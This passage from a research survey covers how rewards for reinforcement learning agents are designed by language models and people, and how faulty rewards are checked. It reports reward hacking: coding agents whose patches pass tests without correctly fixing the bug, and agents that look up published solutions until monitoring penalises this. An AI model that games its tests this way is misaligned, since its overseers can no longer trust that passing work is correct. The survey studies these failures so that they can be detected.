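A reward can move away from the reference and still score well because many different rewards train the same good behaviour. The cabinet reward looks like an example. Another possible reason is that the benchmark score misses part of the goal, so the reward can lose something valuable without scoring lower. Neither the distance from the reference nor the score is enough to tell which explanation is right.

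A direct test would compare pairs of agents with the same benchmark score, one trained on a reward close to the reference and the other on a reward far from it. People who didn't know which was which would judge how well each agent did the task. Equal ratings would make the first explanation more likely. If the judges consistently preferred the agent whose reward was closer to the reference, the score would probably be missing something that the reference includes.

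Another test would follow a single search. People would rank a fixed, varied set of runs, including some in which the agent cheats, and researchers would use that ranking to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for each round's winning reward. A rising coefficient would show that the reward was getting closer to what people want, regardless of its distance from the reference. Neither Ma and colleagues nor *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports either test.

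In the 2026 paper, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated how fully each agent completed its task, without knowing which method had produced the agent. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's measure of the same clips, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating |
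|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On Meta-World, people and the benchmark mostly agreed. The growing distance from the reference there was probably harmless, which favours the first explanation.

On HumanoidBench, the problem was the benchmark's own reward. Of 67 agents, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. Moving a generated reward closer to this reference would therefore not necessarily make it better at rewarding walking.

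The weak agreement on Assistax has a different cause, at least in part. The raters often couldn't see whether the tool touched the person, so they gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. They also couldn't see force on video. One agent that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study is small, and its two raters agreed much more closely on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). It also has no EPIC distances for Assistax or HumanoidBench, so it can't show whether the rewards behind the strange behaviour were unusually far from the reference.

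In these ratings, Claude Opus 5's completion scores differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on high-scoring agents, nearly twice its error on weaker ones. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 for both groups. If the pattern holds beyond this small sample, a search that uses a model as the judge gets the least reliable guidance in the later rounds, when the agents are best.

### How people revise rewards

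People who revise rewards by hand run into similar problems. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) includes the survey of 24 practitioners in which 92% reported using trial and error. It also studies the practice in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid game in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. An agent's score is the number of steps it spends without hunger, out of 200 per episode. A reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

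They first tested whether a good reward for one learner is also good for another. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with different settings of the same algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings were almost unrelated, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward gave about 6 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. Some disagreement was inevitable because changing the discount factor changes which behaviour is optimal, but the rankings also differed when only the learning rate changed. For 107 rewards tested with four different algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

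Thirty people with experience in reinforcement learning then had an hour to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried about four rewards each. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone.

| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Final reward was valid with food and water in adjacent corners | 83% |
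| Final reward was valid with food and water in opposite corners | 47% |
| Set numbers by how good each state seemed | 83% |
| Mentioned how rewards add up over time | 30% |

A reward counted as valid if an agent that maximised it did as well as one that maximised the task metric. By this standard, more than half of the participants submitted a reward that was highest for the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

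One participant explained giving a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, because that was best, and −1 for being both, because that was worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking therefore earns 0.3 on every step without ever eating, even though each number seems reasonable alone. GPT-5 made the same kind of mistake in its rewards for the charger and the package, where an agent could earn more by waiting than by finishing.

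Revision also made some rewards worse. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode when Booth and colleagues tested it with DDQN, a standard algorithm, but finally chose one that gave 0.2. By their measure, 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward to their own choice of algorithm and settings. Some of these cases could be due to chance, because the measure counts a reward as overfitted if any earlier attempt beat it with any one of three standard algorithms, by as little as four steps per episode.

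Automated searches can also overfit a reward to one training algorithm, because they score each reward by training agents with that algorithm. Eureka's final evaluation used new training runs but kept the algorithm and settings from the search, so a reward that benefited from a quirk of that setup would have kept its advantage.

### Describing the faults in words

To study human feedback, Ma and colleagues again used the task of making the humanoid run as fast as possible. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward function, and a person described what was wrong with the result.

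| Round | The person's comment | GPT-4's main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It looks like a forward squat jump | Reward alternating legs and an upright torso, penalise jumping |
| 2 | It looks like a duck walk, with the torso very low | Penalise a low torso |
| 3 | It hops on one foot | Penalise uneven use of the legs and fast rotation |
| 4 | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared | Put the penalty back |

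Twenty students who had no part in the research watched two videos in random order, one of the agent trained with human comments and one of the best agent from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower. The task sentence mentions only speed, so the students preferred the agent that did less well on the stated goal. They were presumably judging the intended goal, which includes running like a person.

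This supports the argument about selection, since a person who watches the agent can correct faults that the metric ignores. But the study compared only one pair of agents. The last comment also came from reading the code, so a user who saw only videos might have missed the lost penalty.

The agent's behaviour matched the human comments better than the reward code did. The term for alternating legs rewards the gap between two joint positions, so an agent could get this reward by holding the joints apart without alternating its legs. The term also uses the first two joints in the list, which are in the abdomen in MuJoCo's version of the robot. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses two entries that, according to the observation code, contain forces on those same joints, rather than the force sensor readings further down the list. The next agent did alternate its legs, but these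 terms are unlikely to be the reason, and with one training run per round the change may have been luck. An agent's behaviour can therefore improve after human comments even when the reward code doesn't do what its variable names describe.

Other methods also have people choose the winners. In *ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues, people compare videos of trained agents, and the language model uses their preferences to write better rewards. *REvolve* (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025) uses people as the fitness function and turns their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. It is designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is partly a matter of opinion. REvolve came out ahead in the 2026 comparison, but the researchers had replaced its human judges with the benchmark's own signals. Its high scores there show that its search works well, but not whether human judges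 would have led it to rewards closer to the goal.

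## Which checks catch a wrong reward before training?

Some checks can reject some wrong rewards before training, and they take less time and compute than training an agent. Training can also miss the fault, because a good score can hide it. None of these checks can show that reward code matches the stated goal in every respect, because each compares the code with a stand-in for the goal, such as a few recorded runs or a model's reading of the description.

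| Check | What it needs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | A test input | The code does not crash on that input |
| Score known runs | Some successful and some failed runs | The reward separates those successes from those failures |
| Compare with a second test | Another test and varied states | The two tests agree on those states |
| Ask a model to compare code and description | The description | The model found no mismatch |
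| Prove a property | A formal version of the description | The property holds for the formal version |

### Running the code

CARD, the reward search that revises a single program in each round, starts with the simplest check, which is to run the program. If a reward that GPT-4 wrote for a robot-arm task crashes, CARD discards it and asks for another, up to ten times. Text2Reward instead sends the error message back to the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), who describe CARD in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, avoid this because a model fixing a crash may also change the logic of the reward.

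Crash rates vary a lot between systems. With a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12% of CARD's programs failed to run, compared with 17% of Eureka's and 48% of those written from Text2Reward's prompt without worked examples.

CARD's first reward for one task shows how little this check establishes. The instruction was "Unlock the door by rotating the lock counter-clockwise." In simplified form, GPT-4 wrote:

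```
reward  = -1.0 * distance(gripper, lock)
reward += -0.1 * size_of_action ** 2
if distance(gripper, lock) < 0.05:
    reward += 0.5 * (1 - gripper_opening)
rotation_reward = 0     # not implemented
```

The reward function runs, but it rewards the arm only for reaching the lock, closing the gripper and moving gently, not for unlocking the door.

Some robot systems do not check a model-written constraint against what the task requires. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging what robots do, found this of both Code-as-Monitor and ReKep. Code-as-Monitor has a model write programs that watch for failures while a robot works, and it tests only whether each program runs. ReKep has a model express goals as constraints on points marked on the objects. Eureka's task metric does provide a check against the task, but only after training.

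### Scoring known runs

CARD's second check, trajectory preference evaluation, asks whether a reward scores successful runs above failed ones. Unlike the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, it needs only a success flag for each run and no ranking by a person. The first reward always goes to training, since there are no runs to score yet, and the trained agent then supplies 100 of them. From then on, the system computes

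score = (1/T) Σ γᵗ rₜ

for each run, where T is the number of steps and rₜ the new reward at step t. By the strict definition, the lowest-scoring success must beat the highest-scoring failure. In practice, the system computes how often successful runs score above failed ones and accepts the reward if that share exceeds 0.8. If the reward fails, the system skips training and sends GPT-4 the share along with details of two runs.

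On the door task, GPT-4's first revision had no effect on the agent's success. After this second kind of feedback, GPT-4 added a bonus of 10 for getting the lock to its goal position with the gripper partly closed, and the success rate rose sharply.

Sun and colleagues divide total reward by the episode length T because episodes usually end on success, so a long failed run can collect more reward than a short successful one. But an agent maximises its total reward, not its average per step. If failing gives more total reward than succeeding, the reward function is faulty, and dividing by T can hide the fault.

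The table applies the printed formula to two very simple rewards, with γ = 0.99 and episodes that end on success.

| Reward at every step | Score of a 100-step success | Score of a 500-step failure | Verdict | Behaviour with the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | Pass | Never finishing |
| −1 | −0.63 | −0.20 | Fail | Finishing as soon as possible |

Both verdicts are wrong. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so a longer run has an average closer to zero. Without discounting, each pair would tie, and the strict test would still reject the sound reward. GPT-5's rewards for the charger and the package had the same type of fault as the reward in the first row. Comparing total returns would be more likely to reveal this fault.

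The check also assumes the benchmark's success flag is correct, so it cannot detect a mistake in the success test. As published, the algorithm ends its loop with a revision, so it does not check the final reward.

CARD used about 14,000 tokens of model input and output per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. On 10 of 12 tasks, agents trained on its rewards did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. Removing the preference feedback lowered success on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues tried it. They do not report how often the check accepted a reward that later trained a bad agent.

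*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) checks GPT-4's success tests against expert and random runs. GPT-4 receives one image of the starting state and one of the finished task. It identifies the goal, splits it into sub-tasks and writes a program to detect when each is complete, mostly by finding objects of a certain colour and shape. The system then tests each program on two expert runs and 100 random ones. The program must report its sub-task complete in both expert runs, to guard against false negatives, and in fewer than 10% of the random runs, to guard against false positives. If it fails either check, GPT-4 has to try again.

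In a grid world with a locked door, GPT-4 first proposed a test that counted the agent as having the key if the agent was close to it. Random agents came that close in 43% of runs, so the test failed the check. The replacement tested whether the key had disappeared from the image. The same kind of inference caused errors in CODE-SHARP's tests for killing creatures, and it is sound only if nothing except the agent can remove or hide the key. Of the 20 programs that GPT-4 had to write across five sets of tasks, 18 needed at least one retry, and a program for finding an M-shaped object needed eleven.

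Venuto and colleagues point out an error that their check would miss. Suppose the task is to put several red blocks in bowls, but the program detects only one of them. An expert puts every block in a bowl, so the program's test is true in both expert runs, and a random arm rarely puts any block in a bowl. They suggest also requiring the test to first become true near the end of an expert run. That would catch the error unless the detected block was the last one placed.

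Random runs are unlikely to reveal false positives that take skill to reach. In the block-stacking experiment, an expert who stacks the blocks would pass the faulty test of the bottom face's height, and an arm moving at random would almost never flip a block. The check would therefore probably accept the test, even though a trained agent could learn to flip the block.

### Comparing with a second test

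A second test can reveal errors in states that no recorded run has reached, if someone can generate those states. Fuzzing automates this by producing many altered inputs and searching for ones that the test wrongly accepts.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to programs that reward language models for correct answers. These programs checked mathematical answers, tool calls (structured requests to other software, in JSON format) and short Python functions. Ray wrote a faulty and a strict version of each checker. The fuzzer altered answers in known ways, such as by changing a value or leaving out a required part, so Ray knew the correct verdict in advance. Both versions judged the same answers, in ten runs with different random samples.

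| Checker | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty version | Accepted by the strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray inserted the bugs deliberately and designed the alterations to trigger them, so these percentages are not error rates for checkers in normal use. The results of adding the missing conditions one at a time are more useful, because an engineer can use them to decide what to fix first. For tool calls, checking the name of the tool lowered the false positive rate from 87% to 75%, and checking the values passed to it lowered the rate to 37%. Three further conditions brought it to zero. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer lowered the rate from 83% to 23%, and a check for contradictory answers did not lower it further.

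Ray also ran existing open-source checkers on some of the altered answers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number, but not as a final answer in the form the strict version required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rules one sets. Another, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them and might have rejected correct calls in the same format too.

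A search that picked answers from a fixed pool and saw only the reward found a wrongly accepted answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. According to Wan and colleagues, such errors matter more in a reward than in most other uses of a checker. Occasional errors average out when a checker only selects training data, but an agent searches for whatever the reward scores highest, so one rare error can be enough to spoil the reward. Their survey recommends that researchers report the false positives a deliberate search can find, and notes that nobody has yet run such a search on a learned checker in robotics.

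Two tests can agree and still share an error, such as a misreading by a model that wrote both. CODE-SHARP's audit reduced this risk by using tests that people had verified.

### Test suites as reward code

The largest audits of this kind concern coding agents, which learn to fix bugs in software repositories. The agent reads a description of the problem and edits the code. Its reward depends on whether the edited program passes a set of tests, so the tests serve as the reward code. A correct fix is often available for anyone to run, which provides a second standard for checking the tests that robot tasks usually lack.

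*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checks the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, against the correct fix for each task. The data came from SWE-smith, a set of tasks made by inserting bugs into real Python projects, and included only runs in which the agent's edit, or patch, passed the tests. Rajan took patches whose text differed from the correct fix, one per task from 12 projects, and ran the program with each patch and with the correct fix on the same inputs.

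| | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, and the comparison gave a clear result | 873 | 100% |
| Behaved differently from the correct fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong, according to a first review by a model | 60 | 6.9% |

The 19.4% is an upper limit on the wrong fixes that the comparison found, since many of the differences were harmless, such as those in output order or formatting. In 15 cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the correct fix. A second model reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. Both models judged 56 patches wrong, and 92 were judged wrong by at least one, which puts the share of wrong patches between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled any of the cases. In a second public training set, the first review judged 5.4% of the patches wrong.

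People wrote the tests that let these patches through, and models did most of the rest of the work.

| Item | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Tests that accepted the 873 patches | The software projects' developers |
| Issues in SWE-smith | A language model |
| Inputs for comparing each patch with the correct fix | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Verdicts on the differences | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
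| Repair tests, in a separate experiment | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The repair experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote extra tests intended to reject known wrong patches, and Rajan ran each test on the correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct patch, so using them as rewards would have penalised correct work. Some had simple mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place, and at least one required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Later versions of the process kept a test only if the correct patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data.

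The number of faults a search finds depends on the model that runs it. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. An unsuccessful search by a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger agent will find nothing. A search can also raise false alarms. Sonnet 4 first appeared to have found such patches for 14 tasks, but for three of them the tests had accepted only the correct fix, which the model had submitted as a wrong one.

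Another method is to corrupt a correct result and check whether the grader still accepts it. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan altered the correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise, and ran 780 altered versions through the tasks' grading programs. Five graders accepted something they should have rejected, and the earlier searches had not found a way to exploit any of these five. Reward designers could do the same with simulator states. For the block-stacking task, they could start from a finished stack, put the red block on the table upside down, and see whether the test still returned true. The test of the bottom face's height would return true, which would reveal the error without an agent having to discover the flip first.

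### Asking a model to judge the match

Where no correct fix or trusted test exists, a model can read the code and decide whether it fits the description. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) measured how well this works for coding tasks. The team builds its tasks from pull requests, which are changes developers propose to a project, and splits each into the fix and its tests. The tests must fail before the fix and pass after it, which shows that they can detect that particular fix, but they may still test something the instruction never mentions.

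The team therefore checks separately whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Some instructions are only a few words long or refer to a private discussion that the agent can't see. Some tests cover a different feature, and others require the exact output of the original fix, including its typos. The remedies differ, because an unclear instruction needs rewriting even if the tests are sound, while a mismatched test rewards the wrong thing however clear the instruction is.

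A Qwen model then judged tasks that people had already labelled. It could open files and run commands before deciding, and its verdict was the majority of three votes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives that the judge finds.

| What the judge sees | Is the instruction clear? | Do the tests match it? |
|---|---|---|
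| The task and its tests | 93.8 | 75.0 |
| Also some worked examples | 92.3 | 78.7 |
| Also the correct fix | 90.8 | 81.2 |

The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover. Even so, a model trained on tasks filtered by such a judge did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The team also found that tasks the agent never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so persistent failure may indicate a bad reward rather than a hard task.

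Model judges have done worse elsewhere. CODE-SHARP's judge, for example, approved the wrong success tests. In Rajan's repair experiment, a judge predicted whether each new test would reject the wrong patch it was meant to catch. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's positive predictions by running the tests, and only 31 were correct. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

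Reading the tests can't reveal how an agent will pass them. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, on average across three benchmarks, 28.6% of one model's attempts passed the tests but also showed suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published solution. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. Monitoring the agent during training and penalising such behaviour reduced the figure to 0.6%.

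### Proving a property

A proof removes the need to trust a judge's verdict, though only for a precisely stated claim. SpecGuard looks for coding tasks in which the description and the tests contradict each other. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, have one model agent read the description and the codebase, without the tests, and write the intended behaviour in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program f can satisfy both:

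there is no f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

For example, if the description specifies the larger of two numbers and a test requires 2 for the inputs 2 and 5, no program can satisfy both. The proof concerns the Lean versions of the description and tests, so it doesn't establish a conflict in the original task if the translation is wrong. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 certified conflicts by hand and found 52 faithful translations, 2 weak ones and 6 spurious ones.

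SpecGuard was tested on two versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks, one with deliberately corrupted tests and one with the original tests. The results below compare SpecGuard with an ordinary model judge, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the only model.

| | SpecGuard | Model judge, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted task: reports a conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Corrupted task: reports no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
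| Corrupted task: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Original task: reports a conflict | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge reported slightly more of the conflicts, but SpecGuard had a much lower miss rate because it marked doubtful cases as inconclusive. SpecGuard's advantage is that it gave a proof that anyone can recheck for 51.1% of the corrupted tasks. With Claude Fable 5, its detection rate rose to 72.8%. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol reported nine, eight of them with proofs, and was inconclusive on twelve.

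The most important limit is that an overly generous test does not contradict the description. If the only test for the larger-number task expects 5 for the inputs 2 and 5, a program that always returns its second input passes. A correct program also passes, so there is no conflict to prove. The wrong patches in SWE-smith's data passed because of generous tests like this. Ruling them out would require proving that every program that passes the tests also meets the specification, which a short list of examples can almost never guarantee.

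Biyani and Dvijotham worked only with coding tasks. Applying the method to a robot's success test would require a formal statement of which states meet the goal. That statement would itself be a success test, so anyone who could write it correctly would not need a model to generate one.

Partial properties are easier to state, and testing them on a few inputs takes almost no time. Two tests would have exposed the mistakes in Eureka's reward for turning an object in the hand. One evaluates the rotation term at the target with both quaternion signs, and the other compares the spin penalty at speeds of 0.6 and 2. Such tests can find only faults that someone has thought to look for, and a reward could pass both and still give credit for turning the object to the wrong target.
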